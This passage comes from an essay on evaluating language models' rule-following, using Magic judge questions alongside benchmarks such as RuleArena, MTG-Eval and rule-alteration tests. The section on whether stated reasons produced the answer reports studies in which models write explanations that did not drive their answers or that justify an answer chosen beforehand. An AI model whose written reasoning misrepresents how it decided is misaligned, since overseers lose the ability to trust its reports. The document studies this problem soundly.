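| Field | Rules | Problems | Task | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 10 | 300 | Work out the cost of a ticket and checked bags | Program |
| NBA transactions | 54 | 216 | Decide whether the rules allow deals between basketball teams | Annotators |
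| Income tax | 31 | 300 | Work out the tax owed or the refund | Program |

The model receives each problem along with the rules for that field, which can reach 20,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues then score its answer in four ways. Let R be the rules relevant to the problem, U the rules the model uses, and C the rules in U that it applies correctly.

- Precision is |U ∩ R| / |U|, the share of the rules it used that were relevant.
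- Recall is |U ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the relevant rules that it used.
- Application correctness is |C| / |U|, the share of the rules it used that it applied correctly.
- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

An invented answer to the Blood Moon question shows how these can differ. Suppose Urborg entered play before Blood Moon, and an annotator has listed five relevant rules. The answer correctly includes the rule that setting a land's type removes its abilities, but it places both effects in layer 6 instead of layer 4, applies the newer effect first, and leaves out dependency.

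| Rule | Relevant | Used | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305.6, mana abilities of basic land types | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 305.7, setting a land's type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 613.1, the order of the layers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 613.7, timestamps | No | Yes | No |
| 613.8a, the definition of dependency | Yes | No | – |
| 613.8b, the effect of dependency | Yes | No | – |

The model used four rules, three of them relevant, so its precision is 0.75. It used three of the five relevant rules, so its recall is 0.6. It applied two of its four rules correctly, so its application correctness is 0.5. Its accuracy is still 1 because its final answer was correct. The timestamp rule puts the oldest effect first. The model reversed this rule and so happened to apply Blood Moon before Urborg, the order that dependency requires. If the cards had arrived in the opposite order, the same reasoning would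 have given the wrong answer.

The scores also depend on which rules the annotator listed as relevant. Dependency overrides the default timestamp order in rule 613.7, so another annotator might reasonably have counted that rule as relevant. The same answer would then have a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.67.

On real problems, models often score well on individual rules but get few final answers right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had a recall of 0.98 and an application correctness of 0.91 on the hardest tax problems, but got only 19% of the final amounts right. A tax return has many lines, and one mistake usually makes the total wrong. Models most often misapplied rules that combine several earlier results.

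### Basketball deals

The NBA problems are the closest of the three to questions about a competitive game's rulebook. Zhou and colleagues took the most commonly used rules from the league's 676-page agreement with its players. The central rule, the salary cap, limits what each team may spend on players. Teams can exceed the cap through many exceptions, some of which are easy to confuse.

In one failure, a team with $140 million in salaries was just below the cap and wanted to sign a new player. The model applied the Non-Taxpayer Mid-Level Exception, which is for teams above the cap and allows a starting salary of about $12.8 million. The correct rule was the Mid-Level Exception for Room Teams, which allows about $8 million. The model found a rule on the right subject and did the arithmetic, but it missed the condition that separates the two exceptions.

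Annotators who knew the league's rules wrote the problems. They invented teams and players, identified them only by letters, and described one or more deals. They then decided whether the rules allowed every deal, named the deal and team at fault if not, and listed all the relevant rules. Each annotator first had to answer every problem in a small trial set correctly. Zhou and colleagues simplified the rules by merging several definitions of a team's total salary into one, so a problem's correct answer could occasionally differ from the answer under the full agreement.

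The table gives o1-preview's results from late 2024. The last column shows its accuracy when the prompt included one worked example of an easy problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy with an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 89 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The low recall suggests that choosing the right rules was a large part of the problem. Across RuleArena, models most often missed rules that apply only in special circumstances, such as the NBA's rule on contracts for players over 38. In the NBA problems, the rules they used wrongly tended to resemble other rules for slightly different situations. Both patterns would cause trouble in Magic, where rule 305.7 matters only when something sets a land's type and is easy to confuse with the ordinary removal of abilities.

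However, recall is less reliable than it looks, because it counts only the rules visible in an answer. A grading model, GPT-4o, read each answer and decided which of the 54 rules it had applied. o1-preview reasons privately before answering, so it may have considered rules that it didn't mention. On the hardest problems, Qwen-2.5 72B had a recall of only 0.31 but an accuracy of 0.30, better than o1-preview's. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses. A model that always called the deals legal would get every legal case right without reading a rule, so that baseline should appear beside the scores.

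The NBA results also don't include a measure of application correctness, because the annotators didn't record the steps of each solution. RuleArena therefore can't fully separate choosing the right rules from applying them correctly in the part where that distinction would be most informative. Magic's judge quizzes explain their answers step by step, which would make application correctness easier to measure.

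### Errors in RuleArena's answers

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked RuleArena's answers against its own rules and found several faults. The tax form says to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative, but the program that produced the answers kept negative results. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers.

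Xiao and Cai then marked the same responses from three newer models against both versions.

| Model | Correct by the original answers | Correct by the revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 of 300 | 261 of 300 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 of 300 | 224 of 300 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 of 300 | 220 of 300 |

In 2024, o1-preview got about 119 of these problems right when graded against the original answers, so models have since improved a great deal at tax. Correcting the answers also narrowed the gap between Haiku and Gemma from 14 problems to 4, so errors in an answer key can affect some models more than others.

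One NBA problem had a different fault. Team Q signed a player with annual raises of 6% and immediately traded the player to Team F, although the limit for such a deal was 5%. The recorded answer named Team H as the team at fault, but Team H doesn't appear in the problem. The marking program would accept an answer that named H and reject an otherwise identical one that named Q. In 46 of the 216 NBA problems, at least one relevant rule was missing from the grading model's list. A model that applied a missing rule perfectly would still lose recall. If a problem had five relevant rules and one was missing from the list, the highest possible recall would be 0.8.

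A more basic weakness of the airline problems is that the rules don't always determine the total. They give some passengers a free allowance without specifying which bags should receive it. In one case that Xiao and Cai traced, this choice changed the total from $1,019 to $949. The official answer uses the cheaper allocation, but the problem includes no instruction to look for it. A Magic question that left out a player's choice would have the same fault.

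### Letting a solver apply the rules

Having a program select and apply the rules is one way to find out how much of the difficulty lies in those two steps. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each field's rules into logical statements once, in advance. For each problem, another model picked out the facts without seeing the rules, and a conventional solver worked out the answer. The table compares this method with asking the same models to answer directly from the rules.

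| Model | Airline, direct | Airline, solver | NBA, direct | NBA, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38% | 100% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1% | 94% | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 97% | 27% | 49% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 61% | 32% | 36% |

On airline fees, the three larger models could extract nearly all the facts they needed, so their errors when answering directly came mainly from mistakes in applying the rules. On the NBA problems, about half the answers were still wrong with the solver. The solver doesn't skip rules or make arithmetic errors, so the remaining errors must come from the extracted facts, the translated rules or the answer key. The translation probably causes many of them. On tax, all four models scored exactly 31% with the solver, which strongly suggests that gaps in the translated rules set the limit.

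The direct scores are probably lower than these models could achieve. Their NBA answers averaged 53 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written reasoning.

Nair and colleagues also found that the solver returned two or three possible answers for 94 of the 300 airline problems, and they added an instruction to choose the cheapest. A solver can help testers find where a set of rules is incomplete, even if the model under test never uses a solver.

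### What supplying the rules changes

Giving a model the rules improves its performance surprisingly little on the NBA problems. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) tested two models on 156 of the problems. They first had a model break the league's agreement into 195 short rules, each with a condition and an action, and then varied what the tested models received.

| Rules supplied | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
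|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 30.1% |
| All 195 | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| The ten passages most similar to the problem | 43.6% | 31.4% |
| Only rules that a model judged applicable | 44.2% | 35.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 answered 67 problems correctly with no rules and 69 with the best selection of rules, a difference that could easily be chance with only 156 problems. The selected rules seemed to help with single deals, where correct answers rose from 33 to 40 out of 61. But correct answers fell from 30 to 25 out of 69 when two deals interacted, and stayed at 4 out of 26 for the most complicated problems. Finding the right rules apparently helped DeepSeek-V4 little when it also had to combine them.

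DeepSeek-V4 probably scored as well as it did without the rules because the NBA's agreement is public and widely discussed, and because the model could sometimes guess. A good score with the rules supplied is therefore weak evidence that a model has used them. The same would be true of Magic, whose rules have been online for decades.

A long list of rules can still help a model. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4 rewrote sentences that Wikipedia editors had criticised as biased. It fixed 32.7% of them without Wikipedia's neutrality rules, 63.5% with all the rules and 68.2% with only the applicable ones, so most of the gain came from supplying the full list. Extra text can also hurt performance in card games. *UrzaGPT* reports that GPT-4o chose cards for a Magic deck less well when the prompt included the cards' abilities as well as their names, although this tests strategy rather than rule-following.

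The method of selecting rules also matters, because an ordinary search ranks passages by how similar their meaning is to the question, and the rule that decides a case may not resemble the question. Rule 613.8 defines dependency by what one effect does to another and isn't specific to lands, so a search based on the text of Blood Moon and Urborg might well miss it. Sun, Xu and Li instead had a model check separately for each rule whether the problem met its condition.

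That would also be difficult in Magic. Urborg's effect depends on Blood Moon's, but a reader can see this only after applying rule 305.7 and finding that Urborg loses its ability. A model that checked every rule once against the original question could reasonably decide that rule 613.8 didn't apply. It would need to search the rules again after each step, as a judge does when one rule leads to another.

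There seem to be no published scores on the NBA problems for the strongest models of late 2026. The large improvement on the tax problems suggests that these models would beat the figures above, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gain because tax problems follow a form line by line.

### Reworded rulings

*MTG-Eval* is a much larger collection about Magic itself, with 80,032 questions and answers for training and testing language models.

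| Type of item | Number | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Card descriptions | 26,702 | The rules text of cards |
| Rules questions | 27,104 | Official rulings |
| Card interactions | 26,226 | Descriptions of known card combinations |

The large number of items is attractive, but most of the answers are already written down. The card descriptions mainly test whether a model remembers what a card does. The rules questions are based on public Gatherer rulings, so a model that has seen a ruling only has to recognise it in different words.

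Rewording a ruling as a question may test very little. For example, a program could turn the 2021 ruling on Urborg into "Does Urborg make lands Swamps if it has lost its abilities?", which practically contains its own answer. A new situation requires more work. Suppose Urborg, Blood Moon and an Island are on the battlefield and a player destroys Blood Moon. Urborg gets its ability back, so the Island can now make blue or black mana. A model that had memorised "the Island makes only blue" would get this wrong.

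The card interactions come from Commander Spellbook, a database of combinations that players have found to work. They are harder than single rulings because a good answer has to explain several steps. But since the combinations all work, a model has little reason to say that one fails, and judges often have to correct players about combinations that only look as if they should work. A tester could change one card in each combination so that it no longer works and ask about both versions.

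MTG-Eval's training and test items may also overlap. The dataset sets aside about 4,000 items for testing and leaves some 76,000 for training. Many Magic cards share an ability, and Wizards often repeats the same ruling on each of them. Unless the split kept those rulings together, a model could be trained on a ruling for one card and then tested on almost the same sentence with another card's name. RulesGuru's questions, which people write around particular situations, are a better starting point.

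### Card combinations and sports questions

In *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs*, Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025) asked models about pairs of cards without telling them the cards' combined effects. They used 75 cards from *Slay the Spire*, a single-player card game, and labelled all 5,625 ordered pairs, including each card with itself. A pair was positive if playing the cards in that order helped the player more than their separate effects would, negative if it helped less, and neutral otherwise. For example, a card that prevents the next damage the player would take forms a negative pair with a card that needs less energy to play each time the player loses health, because the first card prevents a loss of health that would have reduced the energy needed for the second. The prompts explained the game and left out the cards' names.

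GPT-4o did best, with an accuracy of 81%. But 81% of the pairs were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have done equally well. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 on neutral pairs, 0.65 on positive ones and only 0.16 on negative ones. When it called a pair negative, it was right 11% of the time.

Many of the model's errors came from applying the rules incorrectly. In timing errors, it might decide that a card that strengthens future attacks had also strengthened an attack that was already over. In other cases, it treated a card as still in the player's hand after it had been used. Asking the model to copy out the text of both cards and list the events in order reduced some kinds of error, but misunderstandings of the game's rules remained common.

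Some of the disagreements were partly about strategy, however. In one pair, the first card deals damage but shuffles a useless card into the deck, and the second draws three cards. The useless card makes drawing less valuable, but drawing also helps the player get past it. Calling the pair positive or negative therefore takes some strategic judgement, and the researchers had to choose one label. A test of rule comprehension should cover what happens, not whether it is good for the player. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

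Sports questions have so far revealed even less about rule application. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 23 difficult reasoning tasks, one of which draws on SportQA, a set of about 70,000 English questions about sport. The best reasoning model of the time had a harmonic mean score of 44.8% across all the tasks, and the best general-purpose model had 9.8%. One very low score can pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so these figures can't be read as scores for sports rules.

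*Let's Play Across Cultures* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests models on four-option multiple-choice questions about traditional sports and reports results for rules questions separately. Even the old GPT-3.5 got 82.7% of the rules questions right. The questions don't come with a rulebook, so a model mostly needs to remember how each sport works.

BoardgameQA, another task in Kazemi and colleagues' collection, is closer to what a rulebook test needs. It uses invented rules and facts about animals, and states which rule takes priority when two lead to contradictory conclusions. The model has to chain several rules together and notice conflicts, much as a Magic player does.

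### Magic judge questions

There seems to be no solid published study of how accurately 2026 models answer Magic judge questions, with or without access to the rules. The full games described in mage-bench's *About the Project* test strategy as well as knowledge of the rules. A written test could use the existing judge quizzes and, with its owner's permission, RulesGuru.

A tester could ask each question in four separate conversations, including the cards' Oracle text each time and changing only the rules provided with the question.

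| Rules supplied | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| None | Remember, select and apply the rules |
| All the Comprehensive Rules | Select and apply them |
| The relevant rules mixed with similar ones | Select from a short list and apply them |
| Only the relevant rules | Apply them |

If a model does much better with only the relevant rules than with the whole document, its main difficulty is finding the right ones. If it still fails with only the relevant rules, it has trouble applying them. If it scores about the same in all four conditions, it may have learned the rules or the answers in training. The comparison isn't perfect, because a short list is also a hint. A model given rule 613.8 with the Blood Moon question will naturally take dependency into account, even if it wouldn't have done so otherwise. Adding the rules for timestamps and other layers weakens the hint.

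The tester should compare the conditions question by question, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others in the total score, as happened with DeepSeek-V4. A few hundred questions would be enough to detect a large effect of supplying the rules, but not a difference of one or two percentage points.

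## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model can be given the right rules and answer a judge question correctly without using them. For the fourth premise, a tester therefore has to check that the reasoning is faithful as well as valid. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two common types of unfaithful reasoning, one that includes something that didn't affect the answer and one that omits something that did.

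Suppose Blood Moon arrived before Urborg, and four models all answer correctly that the Island makes only blue mana.

| How the model reached the answer | What it wrote | Valid argument | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out the dependency | The dependency | Yes | Yes |
| Applied the older effect first and never considered dependency | Timestamps | No | Yes |
| Guessed | The dependency | Yes | No |
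| Remembered the official ruling | The dependency | Yes | No |

The second model used the wrong rule and would have got the question wrong if Urborg had arrived first. A judge reading its explanation would notice the mistake. But the other three models could have written the same explanation as one another, so the judge couldn't tell from the text which of them had worked out the answer.

### What a citation can prove

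Numbered rules let a program do part of the checking. If a model must give a rule number and a quotation for each step, the program can look up the rule in the stated edition, fail the model if the rule doesn't exist, and compare the wording if it does. It can also check whether the rule is on the answer key's list, as RuleArena's measures do.

A false description of a real rule is harder to catch. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for legal citation checkers, creates such errors by keeping a genuine citation and having a model add or remove limiting language in the statement of what the court decided. A similar error in Magic would be citing rule 305.7 to claim that a land loses its abilities whenever it gains a land type. Under that rule, this happens only when an effect *sets* the land's type.

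*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a whole argument. Its law questions use ten small sets of rules, five of them fictional, with 285 numbered rules in total. Models must cite one rule at each step. A proof program confirms every answer, and another program lists every way to derive that answer without unnecessary steps, so an unusual but valid argument doesn't lose marks.

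On 500 of the benchmark's law and finance questions, five models got 55–69% of the answers right, but a grading model found that they had carried out only 18–27% of the critical steps correctly. The low step scores probably make the models' reasoning look worse than it was. Across the benchmark, the reference derivations averaged about 6,800 tokens and the models' responses about 450, so the models must have left a lot of their reasoning unstated. In a smaller check for actual mistakes, the grading model found them in 12 of 80 responses with correct answers.

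Even when a model's argument is flawless, the model may have guessed the answer or remembered a ruling. If it saw many judges' explanations in training, it can write a good one for an answer it reached another way.

### Changing the rule

A tester can find out more by changing a rule and seeing whether the answer changes with it. For the Blood Moon question, the test would go like this:

1. Ask the question with the current rules and Oracle text, and record the answer and the rules cited.
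2. Remove or reverse one of the cited rules, along with any references to it elsewhere, and leave everything else alone. Tell the model that these rules replace the official ones, since it could otherwise reasonably take the change for a misprint.
3. Work out the correct answer under the altered rules. A judge can do this, or a rules engine if someone makes the same change in its code.
4. Ask the question again in a new conversation and compare the response with the new correct answer.
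5. Repeat the test with a change that shouldn't matter, to see how often the answer changes for no good reason.

| Rules supplied | Island's mana if Urborg arrived first | Island's mana if Blood Moon arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | Blue | Blue |
| Without 613.8 (dependency) | Blue or black | Blue |
| 613.8b reversed, so a dependent effect applies first | Blue or black | Blue or black |
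| 305.7 altered, so lands keep their abilities | Blue or black | Blue or black |
| Without the rule for saddling Mounts | Blue | Blue |

Without rule 613.8, effects apply in timestamp order, so the answer changes only if Urborg entered the battlefield first. Under the altered rule 305.7, Urborg becomes a Mountain but still turns lands into Swamps. A model that always answered "blue" would get five of the ten cases right, so the tester should give credit only when the model answers correctly both before and after a change.

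The choice of which rule to remove matters, because some rules make no difference to a particular answer. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), three small models remained 100% accurate without a redundant rule, but their accuracy fell to 25–30% without an essential one.

If the model's answer follows changes to the rules, the answer depends on the supplied rules. This is good evidence that the answer wasn't memorised, though it doesn't show that every sentence of the explanation is faithful. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered rule or tried to use it and made a mistake.

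### Rule removal in compliance decisions

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on about 3,900 cases from 20 fields of regulation and platform policy. They gave each model a case and a rule and asked whether the case complied. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not".

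Four general-purpose models were right 90–92% of the time with the original rule. Deleting it changed only 5–8% of their verdicts, swapping it changed 8–12%, and reversing it changed 6–14%. (A fifth model, built to screen content for safety, called almost everything compliant.)

Accuracy without the rule stayed within four percentage points of accuracy with it, so the models must have been able to answer most of the questions from the facts alone. If a company sold its customers' medical records without asking, for example, a model hardly needs the regulation to guess the verdict. The results therefore depend on the questions as much as on the models, and a score of 90% is weak evidence that a model used the rule.

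For each of the four models, Sadhu and colleagues found between 94 and 187 cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Swapping the rule changed the verdict in 73–100% of those cases, so the models seem to have used the rule when they needed it. Selecting cases where the verdict had already changed once probably raised these percentages.

A game rulebook could avoid two of the study's limitations. The prompts cut off each rule after 300 characters, so a model may never have seen the clause that mattered. The researchers also counted any change of verdict, right or wrong, because they had no correct verdicts for the altered rules. In addition, the models were fairly old, and the largest was Llama 3.3 70B.

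Sadhu and colleagues also asked models to quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. In the cases where verdicts had been least sensitive to the rule, this didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.8 points. Requiring citations in a Magic test would make the answers easier to mark, but it may not make a model rely more on the rules.

Models can base an answer on a supplied rule even when the facts alone would not lead to it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests this with arbitrary rules, such as an instruction to classify any medical note containing the word "saffron" as immediate, even if the patient has only a minor sunburn. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85–96% of the time overall. A rule that required two code words was harder for some models. One followed it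 every time in one question format but only 48% of the time in another. These rules are much simpler than Magic's, and the prompt labeled them mandatory.

Changing the facts of a case is a weaker test of rule-following than changing the rule. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether a payment crossed a threshold. After training, the model answered both situations correctly in 98.7% of new pairs, up from 30%. The researchers declined to call this rule-following, because the model might have learned a pattern of decisions without reading the rule. They had not yet run the test that would settle the question, which keeps the facts the same and changes only the rule.

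Wu and colleagues' results show why step 5 needs the harmless change. When they altered one decisive fact, three models failed to update 13–24% of their originally correct answers. But when they altered a fact that should have made no difference, the models still changed their answer or gave none in 23–34% of cases. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the change, unless the new answer is correct.

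### Changing a written step

A tester can also edit the model's own reasoning and leave the rules unchanged. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues did this with 12 models on four tasks. In one task, a model filled in a true-or-false checklist about a student's chemistry answer, then gave a grade based on the points for each item. The researchers changed a checklist entry, recalculated the grade from the edited checklist and asked the model for its grade again.

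The models' answers often matched their own working but not the edited version of it. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the working was about 18–23 percentage points lower, on average, when it had to match both before and after the edit. The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B on the task of predicting a short computer program's output. Its answer matched its own notes on the program's steps 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It probably worked out the answer directly from the program, which was still in the prompt.

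When the models only had to pass their working to a tool that did the final calculation, most of these gaps fell below three points. Much of the problem therefore came from the last step, where a model could miscalculate or go back to the original question. Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and tested no closed models, so the strongest current models might behave differently.

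In a Magic test, the tester could change "Urborg's effect depends on Blood Moon's" to "does not depend" in the model's reasoning and ask the model to continue. But a model that understood the rules might notice the false statement and correct it, as a good judge would. Changing the rule instead avoids this problem because the rest of the prompt doesn't contradict the new rule.

The tester should include questions the model originally got wrong. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) used arithmetic problems for which a program could recalculate the answer after every edit. In 1,000 trials with GLM-5.3, counting only the problems the model had originally answered correctly raised its measured faithfulness by 7.4 points. Part of the reason is that leaving out wrong answers leaves out many of the harder problems, where models also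 respond less reliably to edits.

### When the model settles on an answer

A model that remembers a ruling may settle on its answer before it writes any reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using probes, small programs trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it is still reasoning. On a multiple-choice test that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before another model could do so from the written reasoning. On difficult science questions, the answer became predictable from the probes and from the text at much more similar rates, particularly for DeepSeek-R1.

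Blood Moon and Urborg are so famous that a model would probably answer a question about them from memory. An unfamiliar combination of cards is more likely to make the model work through the rules in writing.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found models doing something closer to justifying an answer after choosing it. The researchers could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. Altering the model's internal activity reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

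*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates how often an answer needs a particular written step. The figure was below 18% for general-purpose models, but 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics. A low figure doesn't prove that the written steps played no part in producing the answer, since a capable model may be able to fill in a missing one.

There is also evidence that explanations are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The observers were other models, which made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

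(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5–15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

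The same method would suit Magic. If a model explains its Blood Moon answer by dependency, an observer should expect the same answer when the cards enter the battlefield in the opposite order, but a different answer if the model cites only timestamps.

All these methods are indirect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no gold standard when nobody knows how the model reached its answer. The evidence so far suggests that written reasoning is often informative, more so on hard questions, but that a tester shouldn't assume it is faithful.

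### A Yu-Gi-Oh! exam that marked the reasoning

*Yugioh Judge RC-1 Exam* (2026), a hobby project, shows how marking a model's reasoning can help and how it can go wrong. Its exam shares a name with the test people must pass before applying to Konami's judge programme. In a run on July 1, 2026, the model Gemma 4 31B answered 20 multiple-choice questions, then graded its own answers using the answer key and relevant rulings. A question counted only if the model judged that the answer was right, the reasoning was right and the two agreed.

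Gemma scored 10 out of 20, below the pass mark of 70%. It chose the right answer to 11 questions but lost the mark for one because of its reasoning. In that question, Frank has a face-down card in each of the five zones for Spells and Traps. Frank activates one of them, Metal Reflect Slime, which becomes a monster and moves to another zone. An opponent responds with a Trap, and the question is whether Frank can then play the Spell Forbidden Lance from hand. The answer is yes, because the Slime's move has left a zone empty. Gemma answered yes on the grounds that it was Frank's turn, and didn't mention the zones.

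The grader correctly rejected this reasoning but missed another flaw in it. Gemma inferred that it was Frank's turn because Frank activated the Slime, but players can also activate Traps on an opponent's turn. The question doesn't specify whose turn it is, which is arguably needed to answer it.

Gemma also justified two wrong answers with a rule that the "non-activating player" goes first, which the grader said contradicted the actual rules. If Yu-Gi-Oh! had numbered rules like Magic's and the exam had required citations, a program could have caught the false rule.

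### How far to trust a grading model

The grader ticked "reasoning aligns" for all 20 questions, and at least one of those ticks was clearly wrong. One question was about what happens to a certain Trap monster when an effect turns it face-down and its owner has no free Spell and Trap zone. Gemma answered that it stays where it is, but its note on its confidence gave the correct rule, under which the card goes to the discard pile. The grader ticked the box despite pointing out this contradiction.

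Even if an explanation is correctly marked as supporting the answer, the reasons it gives may not have produced that answer. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the text keeps to a consistent position or explains any change, and if altering the reasoning affects what follows.

Stronger graders need checking too. In the study that found errors in 12 of 80 correct responses, Wu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to mark 320 responses and had people review 64 of them. Pan and Pan cite a 2026 study by Young in which two ways of classifying the same responses gave faithfulness rates of 74.4% and 69.7% and ranked the models differently. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic measures with human labels and finds that the measures fail where models' answers are wrong. The human labels also caused some trouble because the dataset's documentation and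 data gave conflicting meanings for the four label codes.

Judge quizzes offer a simple way to test a grading model. A judge can take correct explanations and plant one error in each, such as putting type-changing effects in layer 6 or misdescribing rule 305.7. The tester then measures how many planted errors the grader finds and how many correct explanations it rejects. The grader should come from a different family than the model taking the test, and a judge should still read a sample of the explanations the grader accepts. The rule-change test needs much less of this work, because a program can compare the new answer with the key without evaluating the explanation.

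## Memory of the game versus reading of the rules

The third premise is that a correct answer shows the model understood the rules rather than remembered the answer. This is hard to establish for a popular game, because almost everything a tester might use is already public. Magic's rules and rulings are online, players have argued about famous interactions on forums for years, and judges publish quizzes with answers. Cranial Insertion (2007), a rules column for Magic players, already described its multiple-choice quizzes as a popular feature.

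Material of this kind ends up in training data. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, searched C4, a large collection of web text, and found Zork and other text adventure games that researchers use as tests. They also cite earlier estimates that 25% to more than 50% of some well-known benchmarks had leaked into training data, and that models scored up to 44.5 percentage points higher on the leaked questions.

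### Knowing the rules and knowing the answer

A test can still be valid if the model saw the rules in training. A judge who answers from memory hasn't cheated, and a model that learned rule 613.8 in training and correctly applies it to two cards it has never seen together has understood the rule. The test is spoiled when the model also saw the answer in training.

| What the model saw in training | What the Blood Moon question still requires |
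|---|---|
| The text of rules 305.7 and 613.8 | Selecting the rules and applying them |
| An explanation of dependency that uses other cards | Noticing that the same pattern fits |
| The official ruling on Urborg | Remembering the ruling |
| The question with its answer | Recognising the question |

The first row matters if the tester wants to claim that the model can follow a rulebook someone hands it, because a model that already knows the rules may never use the supplied copy. It doesn't weaken a claim that the model understands Magic's rules.

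A model can also learn to make legal chess moves without seeing the rules. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a tiny language model, only on chess positions paired with the best move in each. On 300 beginner puzzles, the best version made a legal move in 99.5% of positions and found a correct move in 84.6%. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had trained on chess books, games and websites, found a correct move in 27.9%. Tang had removed the test positions from the puzzles KinGPT trained on, so it was not repeating stored answers.

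Another version of KinGPT, trained on positions from a chess engine's games rather than from puzzles, made legal moves only 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes this to the kind of positions it had seen. But this version was trained on about 55,000 positions, while the best version was trained on 13.4 million, so the amount of data could explain much of the difference. Either way, deleting the exact test questions from the training data doesn't ensure that a model has to reason from rules.

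### Altered rules

One defence is to change the rules so that a model answering from memory gets the wrong answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time this way on 11 tasks. In the chess task, the model read a four-move opening and judged whether it was legal. The researchers then swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked again. White can normally begin by moving a knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, White's knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3 in one move, so this familiar opening move becomes illegal.

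They also asked the models where the knights and bishops started. A model that answers this correctly but misjudges the opening has understood the new set-up but failed to apply it. If it gets both wrong, it may have ignored the instruction. Magic testers could do the same by asking the model to state the altered rule before asking about the cards.

Across the 11 tasks, the models generally did much worse under the altered conditions but still better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models use both reasoning and recall, which seems right, since models that did well under the normal conditions usually did better under the altered ones too. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), rules that contradict ordinary facts also lowered the accuracy of two newer but small models, from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%.

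The choice of alteration matters because a model may already know the altered rule. The models in the 2023 study added numbers better in base 8 and base 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Bringing back damage assignment order would therefore be a poor way to alter Magic's combat rules for a test, because Wizards abolished it only in 2024 and a model could answer from years of old forum posts.

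The alteration should also be hard to undo. If a tester swapped the words "Island" and "Swamp" throughout, a model could swap them back, remember the usual answer and translate it. Models can also recognise a disguised game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), they often recognised tic-tac-toe from its rules although the prompt left out its name and changed the markers. When the researchers retold the game as a story, the models recognised it much less often but played about equally well, so recognition can't have helped them much. Renaming hurt performance more in the GDL games of Świechowski and colleagues.

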